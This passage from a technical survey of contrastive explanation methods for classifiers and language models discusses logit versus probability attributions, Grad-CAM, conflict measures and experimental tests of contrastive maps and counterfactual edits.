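The result has two practical limits. First, when the model is very confident, the common factor is close to zero (about 0.0001 at a probability of 0.9999), so gradients nearly vanish. Lerma and Lucas generally prefer probabilities, but suggest logits for methods affected by this. Second, the factor is the same for every feature, so it doesn't change their ranking in any one explanation.

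The other limit is that a gradient describes only small changes. As the fur fades, "car" gains on "dog". By the time the fur is gone, the weight on "car" has risen from 0.02 to 0.27, which raises the weighted score for fur from 0.05 to about 0.81. Removing the fur therefore lowers the log-probability of "cat" by 0.12, whereas the gradient at the original picture would suggest a drop of only 0.02.

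It also helps explain an odd result from Nguyen, whose rankings for a probability and for its logarithm had a correlation of only 0.47. At a single input, the gradients of these two scores differ only by a common factor, so they must rank the input's features identically. But Nguyen used integrated gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a baseline to the real input, and the factor changes along the path. The equivalence with the weighted contrast is exact for a gradient at one point, but does not carry over to such a sum.

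Using logits makes sense for some purposes. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013), Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman generated pictures that maximised a class's logit. They chose the logit over the probability because a picture can also raise a class's probability by lowering the other classes' scores, without showing anything about the class itself. *A New Method to Visualize Deep Neural Networks* (2016) notes that a fall in a class's probability may likewise mean less evidence for that class or more evidence for another.

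People often make this choice without noticing it. Wang and Wang observe that classifiers built with PyTorch, a programming library, usually leave out the final softmax, so tools that run integrated gradients on them explain logits, even though the method's inventors meant it for probabilities. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) found that integration-based methods did better on logits, while methods based on class activation maps did better on probabilities.

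### Whether signed attributions of every output are enough

A defender of single-output explanations has a strong reply. Many attribution methods are linear, which means that:

attribution of [z(cat) − z(dog)] = attribution of z(cat) − attribution of z(dog)

This holds for plain gradients, for gradients multiplied by the input, and for integrated gradients and Shapley values if both attributions use the same baseline. For these methods, a contrastive attribution adds no information to two signed single-output attributions. A reader who has the "cat" and "dog" columns can subtract one from the other, which also removes any shift. A reader who has every column and the logits can also compute the weighted contrast.

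The two columns contain more information than their difference. Fur scores 0 in the comparison of "cat" with "dog", but so would a feature that the model ignored. A reader who sees only the difference can't distinguish these cases.

I find no flaw in the algebra, but even on this reply a report on "cat" alone is not enough, because the reader also needs the "dog" column. The only disagreement left is over how to present the evidence about the rival output. Format still matters, because a report on a language model would need tens of thousands of columns, and lists of only the top few features for each output usually lack the entries needed for the subtraction.

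Subtraction can also be unreliable when the attributions are only estimates. Nguyen tested integrated gradients on a mixture-of-experts model, a language model that sends each token through a few of its many blocks. The shares should add up to the total change in the logit, but with 200 steps along the path, the median discrepancy was 47% of that change. Fixing the choice of blocks in advance reduced the discrepancy to 17%. In the invented picture, a 10% error in the "cat" logit would be 0.45, nearly as large as the gap between "cat" and "dog". Attributing the gap directly with the same steps would not help, because it gives the same numbers as subtraction.

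### Displays that show only support

The reply depends on keeping the signs, but one of the best-known methods discards them. *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) starts from a late layer of an image classifier, which contains many grids that each show where in the image some pattern occurs. The method averages the gradient of the logit of the class being explained over each grid to get that grid's weight, then multiplies each grid by its weight and adds the results into a single map. It then applies ReLU, which replaces every negative value with zero.

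The method is linear up to that last step. Selvaraju and colleagues added the ReLU because they wanted only regions with a positive influence on the class, and negative regions probably belong to other categories. Without it, the maps were worse at locating objects. The ReLU is therefore sensible for finding the cat in a picture, but when the aim is to explain the choice of "cat", it removes evidence that may have favoured other answers.

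The leash contributes −0.5 to "cat" and 1 to "dog", so the two maps would show 0 and 1. Subtracting the second from the first gives −1 instead of −1.5. In other cases, subtraction loses the whole difference. If one region lowers "cat" by 2 and "dog" by 0.5, and another lowers "cat" by 0.5 and "dog" by 2, both regions are blank on both maps, though the first favours "dog" by 1.5 and the second favours "cat" by 1.5.

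Selvaraju and colleagues also show how to recover what the ReLU removes. They reverse the sign of the gradients and repeat the procedure, which highlights regions whose removal would make the model more confident in the class. They call the result a counterfactual explanation, although it does not identify a change that would alter the decision. Subtracting this map from the ordinary one restores the signed map exactly, so information is lost only if a user publishes the ordinary map or the counterfactual map alone.

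Some methods discard negative values earlier in the computation, so a second map cannot simply restore them. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, note that guided backpropagation and deconvolutional networks drop negative signals at each ReLU during the backward pass. Both can therefore fail to highlight inputs that count against the output. *Grad-CAM++ is Equivalent to Grad-CAM With Positive Gradients* (2022) describes versions of Grad-CAM that use only positive gradients to compute the weights.

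It is hard to say how much evidence such displays usually hide. In *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"*, Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge (2025) repeated Wang and Wang's work on bird pictures, leaving out the final ReLU. In every picture they selected, the ordinary Grad-CAM map had larger negative areas than positive ones, whereas Wang and Wang had reported the opposite. Eriksson and colleagues suspect that the two teams drew their maps differently. Also, a large area need not contain strong evidence.

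### Outputs that do not compete

The argument from shifts applies only when outputs compete through softmax. Some models make a separate yes-or-no prediction for each label, so one picture can be both "cat" and "outdoors". They compute each label's probability from its own logit z alone, using the sigmoid function p = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)). Adding g to every logit would change these probabilities, so the probabilities determine each logit.

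Such a logit is the log odds of yes against no, so an attribution of it is already contrastive. Wang and Wang prove that, with only two classes, the weights of a model with a single sigmoid output are equivalent to the difference between the two classes' weights in a softmax model.

If the invented classifier used sigmoids, its logits would give probabilities of 0.99 for "cat", 0.98 for "dog" and 0.50 for "car". Removing the fur would lower "cat" to 0.82, while removing the ears would lower it only to 0.92, so fur would be the most important evidence for "cat", as in the single-output attribution. Asking why the model chose "cat" rather than "dog" would make little sense, because it would assign both labels. The question would become relevant again if a later step kept only the highest-scoring label.

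### Contrasts between inputs

Integrated gradients and Shapley values already involve a different contrast, between the input and a baseline. Integrated gradients assigns shares that add up to the score for the real input minus the score for the baseline. Shapley values average the effect of switching each input feature from its baseline value to its real one, over every possible order of switching. Shrikumar and colleagues' method, DeepLIFT, also measures differences from a baseline. They advise users to ask "what am I interested in measuring differences against?" They used a blank image for handwritten digits and shuffled sequences for DNA.

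A baseline provides a second input to compare under the same output, whereas a foil provides a second output. Shifts can therefore still change a single-logit attribution that uses a baseline. In the altered classifier, integrated gradients with a leash-free picture as the baseline would still assign the leash 9.5 towards "cat".

One can use a baseline and a foil together, but the result explains how the gap between the outputs changed from the baseline, which may not match the decision. Suppose the classifier scored "dog" 1 higher than "cat" even on a blank picture. The fur, ears and leash would still contribute a total of 0.5 in favour of "cat" over "dog", but the model would answer "dog", which would still lead by 0.5. Opoku and Banahene (2026), in *Signed Evidence Flow*, count the initial lead as one more piece of evidence, so that the total matches the decision.

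After choosing a foil and a baseline, users still have to decide which inputs can receive a share of the attribution. When Nguyen explained each word of a language model's answers, the words already generated received 29% of the attribution and the question received 25%. Someone who used these shares to measure the prompt's influence would underestimate it, a mistake Nguyen calls the self-attribution fallacy. Excluding the generated words also changed the ranking of the prompt's words, and the new ranking had a correlation of 0.63 with the old one.

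A foil might have some of the same effect. In Nguyen's translation example, "Le chien est" supports "blanc" (white) about as well as "noir", so much of its share of the attribution should cancel when the two are compared, leaving "black" as the main reason. Nguyen's experiments did not include foils, so this is only a plausible guess.

A foil also does not remove the general limits of these methods. Nguyen cites a theorem by Bilodeau and colleagues (2024) about linear methods, such as integrated gradients, whose shares add up to the full change in the score. It shows that these methods can do no better than random guessing at some tasks, including telling people how to get a different result. The theorem also applies when these methods are used on a logit difference, because that is a score too.

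### Strong evidence that cancels

A contrastive score can also hide evidence if the user sees only the total. Opoku and Banahene separate the evidence for a decision into support, the sum of the positive shares, and opposition, the sum of the negative shares with their signs removed. They define conflict as:

conflict = 2 × (the smaller of support and opposition) / (support + opposition)

The measure is 0 when all the evidence points the same way and 1 when the two sides are equal. With more than two classes, the reported value is the highest from comparing the winning class with each of the others.

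For "cat" against "dog", support from the ears is 2 and opposition from the leash is 1.5, so conflict is 3/3.5, or 0.86. For the "cat" logit alone, support is 5 and opposition is 0.5, so conflict is only 0.18. A signed single-output explanation would make the evidence look almost one-sided, even though the evidence separating "cat" from "dog" nearly cancelled out.

Opoku and Banahene prove that the net score does not determine conflict unless it also determines the total evidence. A picture in which faint ears added 0.5 to "cat" and nothing else distinguished the two labels would have the same gap of 0.5 but no conflict. Opoku and Banahene also argue that high conflict makes a decision easier to overturn. That is true when the total evidence is fixed but not when the gap is fixed, because the margin they define is always half the gap, or 0.25 for both pictures.

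Whether conflict predicts mistakes is therefore a question for experiments. In simulated data, Opoku and Banahene found an error rate of 6.2% in the quarter of cases with the least conflict and 35.8% in the quarter with the most, but this comparison does not hold the model's confidence fixed. In tests on real data that took confidence into account, conflict still improved the ranking of likely errors on several tasks, but on some financial tasks confident predictions were riskier when they had little conflict. Opoku and Banahene recommend checking on separate data whether more conflict means more or less risk before using it to decide which predictions a person should review.

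The measure also depends on how finely the user divides the evidence. If the ears' contribution of 2 were the sum of 3 for their shape and −1 for their size, listing these separately would raise conflict from 0.86 to 0.91 without any change in the model or the picture.

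## Tests of contrastive input explanations on classifiers and language models

Cynthia Rudin's 2019 article *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models* includes two heatmaps of the same photograph of a dog. One shows the evidence for "Siberian husky" and the other the evidence for "transverse flute", but they are nearly identical. Someone who saw only the first might well accept it as the reason the model answered "husky".

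Such cases are mathematically possible with softmax. Experiments on real models test whether they occur, and whether comparing the answer with a competing output helps.

### Maps that look the same for every label

Gu, Yang and Tresp (2018), in *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation*, found the same problem in layer-wise relevance propagation. This method passes a class's logit backwards through the network. Each unit divides the amount it receives among the units that fed it, until the whole amount reaches the pixels. Gu and colleagues applied it to three classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. For each picture, the maps for the three most probable classes were almost identical to each other and to a fourth map, drawn for ten classes picked at random from the top hundred.

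They attribute the similarity between explanations for different classes to inactive units, which receive nothing in the backward pass whichever class it starts from. The same pixels are therefore highlighted for every class, and only the amounts differ.

To fix this, they run the backward pass twice with the same total. The first pass starts from the class being explained, and the second spreads the total equally over all the other classes. They then subtract the second map from the first and replace negative values with zero. For pictures containing both a zebra and an elephant, the plain maps covered both animals whichever label they explained, while the contrastive map for "zebra" covered only the zebra. Because negative values are removed, the final map compares outputs but still shows only support for the class being explained.

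In one test, Gu and colleagues checked whether the highlighted area fell inside a box drawn around the named object. The contrastive maps consistently did better than the plain ones, so the subtraction removes background and other objects. But the box only marks where the object is, and a classifier may rely on something else.

In another test, they covered a small patch around each map's highest point and measured how far the logit for that map's class fell. On AlexNet, an early image classifier, the average fall was 0.21 for the contrastive map and 0.16 for the plain one. On the larger VGG16, the falls were 0.38 and 0.37, and guided backpropagation beat both with 0.45, although its maps also barely depend on the class. The test cannot penalise a map for this because it measures only one class's logit, while covering a patch of fur, for example, lowers the logits for both "cat" and "dog".

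Treating all rivals equally can also make a map credit the wrong input. Iwana, Kuroki and Uchida (2019), in *Explaining Convolutional Neural Networks using Softmax Gradient Layer-wise Relevance Propagation*, show this with a toy network in which the penalties from two rivals cancel the unit that matters most for the target class. They weight each rival by its probability, as Wang and Wang's weighted contrast does. For a picture labelled "spider web", their map leaves out the spider almost entirely. The spider may have supported "spider web" but supported the names of spiders even more, as the fur supported both "cat" and "dog", yet a reader might conclude from the map that the model ignored it.

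### Keeping some regions and blurring the rest

Wang and Wang designed a test that involves a rival class. They used five collections of pictures whose classes look alike: birds, aircraft, food, flowers and cars. From these they selected pictures for which the classifier gave its second choice a probability above 10%. For each of the top two classes, they blurred everything except the regions that a map marked as positive, then repeated the test keeping only the negative regions. Each time, they measured the class's share of the top two classes' combined probability. If a map separates the two classes well, keeping its positive regions should raise that share and keeping its negative regions should lower it.

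Eriksson and colleagues repeated the test on the birds with their own code and their own trained classifier. They also made both methods blur the same number of pixels. These are their average shares for Grad-CAM maps with Gaussian blur:

| | Unaltered picture | Positive regions kept, original map | Positive regions kept, contrastive map | Negative regions kept, original map | Negative regions kept, contrastive map |
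|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top class | 0.712 | 0.747 | 0.858 | 0.428 | 0.271 |
| Runner-up | 0.288 | 0.461 | 0.759 | 0.402 | 0.199 |

The result is clearer for the runner-up species. When the researchers kept the parts of the image that the original map marked as evidence for it, its share rose from 0.288 to 0.461, still less than half. With the contrastive map, its share rose to 0.759. The original map had mostly highlighted the bird, which is evidence for both species.

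More surprisingly, keeping only the regions that the original map marked as evidence against the runner-up raised the runner-up's share from 0.288 to 0.402. Wang and Wang had found a rise in all five collections. For cars, the share rose from 0.279 to 0.405, whereas with the contrastive map it fell to 0.102. A region can raise the runner-up's share if it lowers the runner-up's logit by 1 and the top class's logit by 2. A signed single-output explanation would correctly mark that region as evidence against the runner-up, even though the region favours the runner-up over the top class.

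Part of the rise may come from the blurring itself, which removes information and could pull both shares towards one half whichever regions remain. Neither team's table includes randomly chosen regions to check this. Such an effect could not explain a share of 0.759, though, because that is above one half.

The results also depend on what replaces the removed regions. For one method on the flower pictures, Wang and Wang found that keeping the original map's positive regions raised the top class's share from 0.715 to 0.778 when they blurred the rest, but lowered it to 0.700 when they replaced the rest with zeros. The contrastive map did better in both cases.

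Eriksson and colleagues extended the test to XGradCAM, a variant of Grad-CAM, and got similar results. The runner-up's share rose to 0.504 with the original map and 0.785 with the contrastive one. Their contrastive version of another method, FullGrad, worked less well. It produced maps that were negative everywhere, so they had to rescale the maps to show any contrast, and they left FullGrad out of the blurring test.

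### Explaining all the likely labels

A picture may contain several objects, each with its own competing labels. *Two-Stage Holistic and Contrastive Explanation of Image Classification* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes a photograph that a classifier labelled "cello" with a probability of 0.839, followed by "acoustic guitar", "banjo", "violin" and "electric guitar". "Violin" had a probability of only 0.021 but was the main competing label for the same object. The guitar labels referred to a different part of the picture.

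Their method, CWOX, first groups labels that the classifier often ranks highly together. It then draws one map for each group against the other groups, and one for each label against the others in its group. For the cello, the group maps separate the right side of the picture from the left. The label maps show that the bottom of the instrument's body favours "cello" over "violin", while the middle of the strings favours "violin".

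Each map keeps only positive differences, so the strings appear in the map for "violin" but not in the one for "cello". CWOX therefore covers opposing evidence by explaining the rivals too, and publishing only the winner's map omits that evidence.

Xie and colleagues tested the maps on 10,000 ImageNet pictures by deleting the highest-ranked pixels first. As pixels were deleted, they tracked the probability of the map's label multiplied by one minus the probability of its rivals. This product should fall quickly if the map highlights the pixels that separate the label from its rivals, so a smaller area under its curve is better. With Grad-CAM maps on the ResNet50 classifier, the area was 0.0058 for CWOX and 0.0075 for separate maps of each label. An older contrastive method, which multiplies one map by the inverse of another, scored 0.0077, so a contrastive method can do worse than separate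 maps if it combines the maps poorly.

They also asked 120 students to match two heatmaps with two easily confused labels. Half the students had experience with image models, and each student saw heatmaps from only one method.

| Maps shown | Correct matches, experienced students | Correct matches, beginners |
|---|---|---|
| Separate map for each label | 45% | 40% |
| Older contrastive method | 57% | 51% |
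| CWOX | 83% | 75% |

Guessing would give 50%, so the separate maps did not help. This is strong evidence that people can't tell from such maps what distinguishes two labels. It is weaker evidence that the students understood the classifier, because they could often use their own knowledge of the objects. In one example, the map that highlights a red cross obviously goes with "ambulance" rather than "police van". If a classifier recognised ambulances by the road surface, an accurate map would make the matching harder.

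### When the score favours the method

Another experiment by Wang and Wang shows a weakness in this kind of evidence. Using nine classifiers and 50,000 pictures, they changed each pixel very slightly in the direction that, according to an explanation, would favour the target class. Following the gradient of the logit raised the logit, while following the weighted contrast raised the probability and the accuracy more. Eriksson and colleagues confirmed the pattern after correcting errors in the published equations and learning from Wang and Wang that the limit on each pixel's change had been 0.003, not the reported 0.001.

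The result is close to guaranteed because a test scored by class probability favours methods built from class probability. If each pixel can change only by a tiny amount, moving every pixel according to the sign of a score's gradient raises that score the most. The weighted contrast points in the same direction as the gradient of the probability, so following it should raise the probability the most, just as following the logit's gradient should raise the logit the most.

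The objection is weaker against the blurring tests. Blurring half a picture is a large change, and a gradient is only reliable for small ones, so the contrastive maps could have failed. They succeeded with several fillings and in tests by two separate teams.

The choice of score is also justified, because the share of probability between two labels depends only on their logit difference. A test of why a model chose one label rather than another should therefore measure that difference. Gu and colleagues measured the fall in a single logit, which addresses a different question, and different methods do best on it.

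The objection does rule out using these scores to show that everyone should prefer contrastive maps. A high score means that the map shows what separates the labels, which is useful only to someone who wants to know that. Wang and Wang themselves report that maps based on logits locate objects better, and they recommend choosing a map according to the purpose.

Tests that alter the input have other limits, whichever score they use. A half-blurred bird is unlike anything in the training data, so the classifier may be reacting to the blur. If a picture contains two signs of the same species and either is enough to identify it, removing only one changes the score little, so both look unimportant. The tests also use only inputs and outputs, so they can't distinguish two models that respond identically to every altered picture but reach their answers by different internal steps. For example, only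 one of the models might compute evidence for a rival species and then suppress it.

### Contrasts in text classifiers

Researchers working on text took up the idea a few years later, with models that are now old. Jacovi and colleagues studied RoBERTa, a language model from 2019 that they trained to classify text. Their method uses h, the vector from which the model computes its logits. The difference between two labels' rows of weights, w, gives the direction that separates the labels:

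u = w(fact) − w(foil)

They project h onto this direction, which keeps only the part of the vector that distinguishes the two labels:

projected h = [(u · h) / (u · u)] × u

To measure the effect of a word or concept, they remove it from the input or the vector and calculate:

contrastive effect = p(fact) / [p(fact) + p(foil)] before removal − the same ratio after removal

A positive value means that the word or concept favoured the fact over the foil.

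The ratio depends only on the gap between the two logits, which the projection leaves unchanged, so the measure would give the same values without the projection. The measure is contrastive only because the ratio includes the foil. The projection matters for other purposes, such as finding how much of the model's behaviour depends on distinguishing a particular pair of labels.

In one task Jacovi and colleagues studied, a model had to decide whether a second sentence follows from a first, contradicts it, or does neither ("neutral"). Earlier research had found that models tend to answer "follows" when the second sentence repeats words from the first. Jacovi and colleagues found that this overlap had an effect of 0.433 when the foil was "neutral" but only 0.006 when it was "contradicts". The model used repeated words to decide whether the sentences were related, but hardly used them to decide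 whether the sentences agreed. A single-output explanation would show only that overlap supports "follows".

Their other task was to predict which of 27 professions a person had from a short biography. Information about gender had an effect of 0.804 on the choice of "paralegal" over "attorney". The next largest effect for any predicted profession was 0.225, for "professor" over "teacher". In the data, 9% of the paralegals and 62% of the attorneys were men. The contrast is useful here because it shows an auditor which choices gender influences most. Names and pronouns, for instance, made almost no difference to the choice of "paralegal" over "composer".

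Jacovi and colleagues also compared the words highlighted with and without a foil in examples where the model had made a mistake. The plain highlight usually matched the contrastive highlight for one of the foils, most often the correct label. They suggest that a plain explanation may have an unstated foil. They show only a few examples, but the pattern fits the contrastivist view. It also means that the plain highlight was often the one a person looking for the mistake would have wanted.

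### Choosing one next word over another

Yin and Neubig brought contrasts to language models, using GPT-2 and the similar GPT-Neo. They adapted three existing methods by replacing the score of the model's chosen word with the difference between its score and the foil's:

- Gradient norm adds up the sizes of the gradient's entries for each input word, ignoring their signs.
- Gradient times input multiplies each word's gradient by the vector that represents the word and adds the results, so it keeps the sign.
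- Erasure replaces a word's vector with zeros and measures how far the difference between the two scores falls.

Yin and Neubig's first test used pairs of sentences in which one word makes the difference between good and bad grammar. In "Many teenagers were helping themselves", the word "teenagers" is the reason to write "themselves" rather than "herself". They wrote rules to find the word that determines the correct choice in 12 sets of such sentences, and checked how highly each explanation ranked it. They averaged 1 divided by the rank, so a perfect score is 1.

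For the "teenagers" set, adding a foil raised GPT-2's score from 0.50 to 0.86 with gradient times input, and from 0.73 to 0.95 with erasure. Contrastive explanations did better overall, and for most methods the gain was larger when the deciding word was further from the prediction.

Contrastive explanations did clearly worse in some tests. When the deciding word came immediately before the prediction, as in "this mouse" rather than "this mice", the plain version of gradient times input scored 0.98 and the contrastive version only 0.51. The plain method did well because it tends to pick the last word regardless of what it is explaining, and in this set the last word was right. The contrastive method should still have found that word. In another set, adding a foil lowered GPT-Neo's erasure score from 0.96 to 0.56.

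The test also assumes that the models get the grammar right by relying on the words that determine the correct form. If GPT-2 predicted "themselves" because of some other word, a faithful explanation would score badly.

In their second test, ten graduate students in machine learning predicted which of two words GPT-2 had chosen, giving 4,000 answers in total. GPT-2 had chosen the wrong word in half of the examples, so knowing the right word was not enough to predict its choice.

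| Explanation shown | Correct predictions | Correct when GPT-2 was wrong | Rated useful |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.4% | 48.3% | – |
| Gradient times input | 64.0% | 49.8% | 62.1% |
| Contrastive gradient times input | 65.6% | 52.3% | 63.9% |
| Erasure | 63.1% | 47.3% | 46.5% |
| Contrastive erasure | 64.6% | 52.3% | 64.9% |

Adding a foil improved accuracy slightly, by about 1.5 percentage points, with a p-value of 0.050, right at the usual threshold for significance. With erasure, the share of explanations that students called useful rose by 18 points, far more than the students' accuracy did. People's opinions of an explanation may therefore be a poor guide to how much it helps them.

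To address the size of the vocabulary, Yin and Neubig also produced explanations for a given chosen word against 10,000 different foils and grouped the foils whose explanations were alike. When the chosen word was "he", for example, "she", "her", "herself" and "hers" fell into one group. A user may therefore only need to pick a foil from the right group.

In translation, a foil can shift an explanation towards words the model has already written. A plain explanation of why a model translated "your" as the formal French "votre" highlighted only English words. When Yin and Neubig made the informal "ton" the foil, the explanation also highlighted "Vous" and "pouvez", which the model had written earlier in the sentence. Those words settle the level of formality, which the English "your" leaves open. A foil therefore reduces the share of the explanation that goes to earlier output only when that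 output supports both words equally.

### Mistakes on realistic tasks

*Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, published in April 2026, tests contrastive explanations on more recent models and longer texts. The researchers collected mistakes that small Qwen3 models made on four benchmarks. They then attributed the logit difference between a wrong token and a better one, using a version of relevance propagation designed for transformers.

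To find the pairs, the researchers had four language models each propose the first token at which an answer went wrong, and people checked the cases where at least two models agreed. The researchers accepted a foil only if replacing the wrong token with it led to a correct answer. They also required the wrong token's logit to be more than 1 higher than the foil's, so the wrong token was at least 2.7 times as probable as the foil.

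| Benchmark | Type of task | Failures collected | Share with a clean pair | Share excluded for lack of a foil |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Following instructions | 265 | 20.8% | 67.3% |
| GAIA2 | Long tasks using software tools | 300 | 17.0% | 68% |
| MATH | Mathematics | 91 | 40.7% | 37.7% |
| EvalPlus | Programming | 270 | 19.6% | 36.8% |

The number of cases behind these shares is unclear. For IFEval, 20.8% of 265 would be 55, but an appendix lists 21 clean cases. The exclusions reported for that benchmark would also leave only 13.5%, rather than 20.8%.

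By every count, most failures had no clean pair. Often no single token would have corrected the answer, at least for a model of that size. In programming, the most common obstacle was that the researchers could not identify the first wrong token. A rule that every explanation must name a foil would be hard to follow in such cases, unless users accepted foils that do not lead to a correct answer.

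For the clean cases, two researchers examined scores showing which input words supported the wrong token and which supported the foil. On every benchmark except MATH, they could identify a likely cause from these scores alone in most cases. The most common pattern was that the model gave too little weight to a relevant word. Less often, it gave too much weight to an irrelevant one, and sometimes it did both. These labels depend on judgement. The researchers agreed on the pattern in only 39% of IFEval cases and 58% of EvalPlus cases before discussing their definitions, and in 83% of EvalPlus cases afterwards.

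In one case, a user asked for a travel itinerary for Japan in a Shakespearean style, without any commas. The smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, wrote "In the land of thy golden halls" and then a comma. The researchers used "and" as the foil and found that the word "commas" in the instruction did not count against the comma, though it should have. In a model with 4 billion parameters, it clearly did.

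The researchers return to this case in an appendix and credit their method with giving "not allowed" and "commas" more importance than a plain gradient does. That seems to conflict with the claim that the model underweighted the instruction. Both can be true if "commas" had a large share with the wrong sign, so that mentioning commas made a comma more likely, or if its share was small but the plain gradient showed an even smaller one. These would be different faults in the model, and a reader would need both the sign and the size of the share to tell them apart.

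In another case, the model chose a word despite strong evidence against it. A user asked the model to repeat a request before answering it, and to put each suggested name in double angular brackets. The model repeated the request, but then wrote "First", a word from the instructions, where it should have opened the brackets. The words about brackets counted heavily against "First", yet its logit was still 5.25 higher than that of the opening brackets. A list of only the words supporting "First" would have suggested that the model had overlooked the instruction about brackets, but the instruction had a large effect that was still too small to change the output.

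The method did poorly on mathematics, where many mistakes remained unexplained even after the researchers traced the scores through the model's layers. In one example, the model had written that 1.0175 to the power of 20 is about 1.4, and it preferred 0 to the correct next digit, 1. An attribution can show that the model used the number and the exponent, but the mistake lies in what it did with them. Using 1 as the foil makes the question precise, but the answer can't be found in the input.

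The researchers also checked the scores by masking the highest-ranked words until the wrong token was no longer the model's first choice. This took 1.7 words on average across 60 cases, compared with 3.7 for a gradient method, so the scores identify words that the mistake depended on. But both methods explained the same logit difference, and the researchers did not try a single-output attribution, so the test cannot show whether including the foil helped.

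The researchers also tested how much the choice of foil matters by trying three other foils for each of 12 randomly chosen cases. On average, 7.5 of the ten words that most strongly supported the wrong token stayed the same. The researchers take this as a sign that their conclusions do not depend on the exact foil.

The overlap is reassuring for anyone who has to choose a foil, but it was checked in only 12 cases and only for supporting words. Words that favour the foil seem more likely to change when the foil does. The overlap may also weaken the case for contrastive explanations, because if most of the top words stay the same whatever the foil, an attribution of the wrong token's logit alone might have found them too.

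## What changing the input reveals

Someone who cannot interpret attribution scores can change the input and see whether the output changes. This is the most direct way to find out what would have led to a different result. Researchers also use such changes to compare an output with a specific alternative, and to define, without reference to any alternative, when part of an input explains an output.

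### The nearest input with a different result

*Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposed explaining an automated decision by describing a small change to the input that would have altered it. For example, a bank might tell an applicant that it refused them a loan because their annual income was £30,000, and that it would have offered them one if their income had been £45,000. The applicant can use this to check the data, contest the decision or apply again later, without knowing how the model works.

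To find such a change, they keep the model f fixed and search for a new input x′ that gives a target output y′ but stays close to the real input x. The search minimises:

λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The first term is large when the output misses the target, and the second is large when the new input is far from the real one. The search raises λ, the weight on reaching the target, until the output is close enough. Wachter and colleagues suggest this measure of distance:

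d(x, x′) = sum over features k of |x(k) − x′(k)| / MAD(k)

MAD(k), the median absolute deviation, is the median distance of feature k's values from their median in the data. Dividing by it makes changes in pounds of income comparable with changes in years of employment. Adding up absolute changes also tends to leave most features unchanged, which keeps the explanation short.

Wachter and colleagues changed the inputs to a small neural network that predicted law students' first-year grades from their earlier grades, entrance exam score and race. The network predicted below-average grades for one Black student with an exam score of 28. It would have predicted average grades if the student had scored 33.5 and been white.

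A counterfactual explanation uses the target y′ as a foil, but it does not show which parts of the real input favoured the actual output over y′. In the invented picture, the counterfactual about the ears leaves out the leash, which a signed contrast with "dog" would include.

In *Why this and not that?*, Geibinger, Jaakkola and colleagues (2025) distinguish contrasts from counterfactuals in formal logic, partly following Lipton's Difference Condition. Suppose a program outputs "two" when exactly two of three switches are on, and "one" when exactly one is on. In the first case switches 1 and 2 are on, and in the second only switch 1 is. The contrast is that switch 2 is on in the first case and off in the second. The explanation also includes what the cases share, that switch 1 is on and switch 3 is off, because switch 2 alone does not determine either output. If only one case is real, the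 explanation has to compare it with a hypothetical one, and the contrast becomes a counterfactual.

The shared part keeps information that a logit difference cancels. Geibinger and colleagues give the example of explaining why one animal is a cat and another a dog. Neither animal can fly, so this doesn't distinguish them, but it may belong in the shared part because it separates both from crows.

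### Explanations that cite something absent

Doctors often explain a diagnosis by what the patient lacks. *Explanations based on the Missing* (Dhurandhar, Chen and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a patient with a cough, a cold and a fever, which could mean flu or pneumonia. The absence of sputum and chills points to flu. The paper calls such absences pertinent negatives. Pertinent positives are a minimal set of present features that would produce the same answer if everything else were blank.

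To find a pertinent negative, their method may only add to the input, for example by brightening dark pixels. It looks for a small addition that minimises a weighted sum of penalties, the main one being:

max{score of the original class − highest score of any other class, −κ}

The method computes the scores of the original class and its rival after the addition. This penalty falls as the rival's score rises relative to the original's, and stops falling once the rival leads by κ. Other penalties keep the addition small and the picture realistic. For a handwritten 3, the method found that adding a short horizontal line at the top would have turned the digit into a 5.

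Many attributions cannot show how much an absent feature would have mattered if it were present. For example, a method that multiplies each input by its gradient assigns zero to any feature whose value is zero.

Dhurandhar and colleagues distinguish pertinent negatives, which are features whose absence supports the answer, from features whose presence lowers the answer's score. For example, the absence of sputum supports a diagnosis of flu. They argue that people who ask why a model gave an answer mainly want the evidence for it, and that opposing evidence matters less. Their method would therefore leave the leash in the invented picture out of the explanation.

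Their experiment does not test that claim. Experts judged explanations of 45 invoices that a network had classified as low, medium or high risk. They accepted 94.7% of the pertinent negatives, 90.3% of the pertinent positives and 88.2% of the supporting features from layer-wise relevance propagation. The last two rates differ by only about one invoice, and the experts saw no opposing features to compare with the pertinent negatives.

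The search also determines the foil. One invoice was rated medium risk, and the nearest change, putting the vendor on a list of forbidden parties, would have made it high risk. Someone who wanted to know why the invoice was not low risk would learn nothing from this.

### Edits and rules aimed at a chosen foil

Ross, Marasović and Peters (2021), in *Explaining NLP Models via Minimal Contrastive Editing (MICE)*, let the user choose the foil. In their example, the edited word depends on that choice. The question is where to find a clean pillow case that is not in use, and the answer is "the drawer". Deleting "not" changes the answer to "on the bed", while replacing "clean" with "dirty" changes it to "in the laundry hamper".

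Their method, MiCE, uses a second language model as an editor. They hide parts of training texts and train the editor to fill the gaps in a way that suits a given label. To explain a decision, they hide the words with the largest gradients, give the editor the foil as the label, and try its suggestions on the original model. They adjust how much text they hide and stop when an edit produces the foil. In these tests, the foil was the model's second choice:

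| Task | Texts for which an edit produced the foil | Average size of edit, as a share of the text's length |
|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, positive or negative | 100% | 17.3% |
| Newsgroup posts, six topics | 99.2% | 26.1% |
| Multiple-choice reading questions | 91.5% | 33.1% |

The pillow-case edits are easier to interpret than most such edits would be. An average edit to a 230-word review would involve about 40 word changes, and the method does not restore words whose replacement made no difference. A reader can see that the edited review gets the other label but not which changes were responsible.

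Single-output attributions helped find the edits. When Ross and colleagues trained the editor on randomly hidden words instead of words with large gradients, the average edit to a film review grew from 17.3% to 25.7%.

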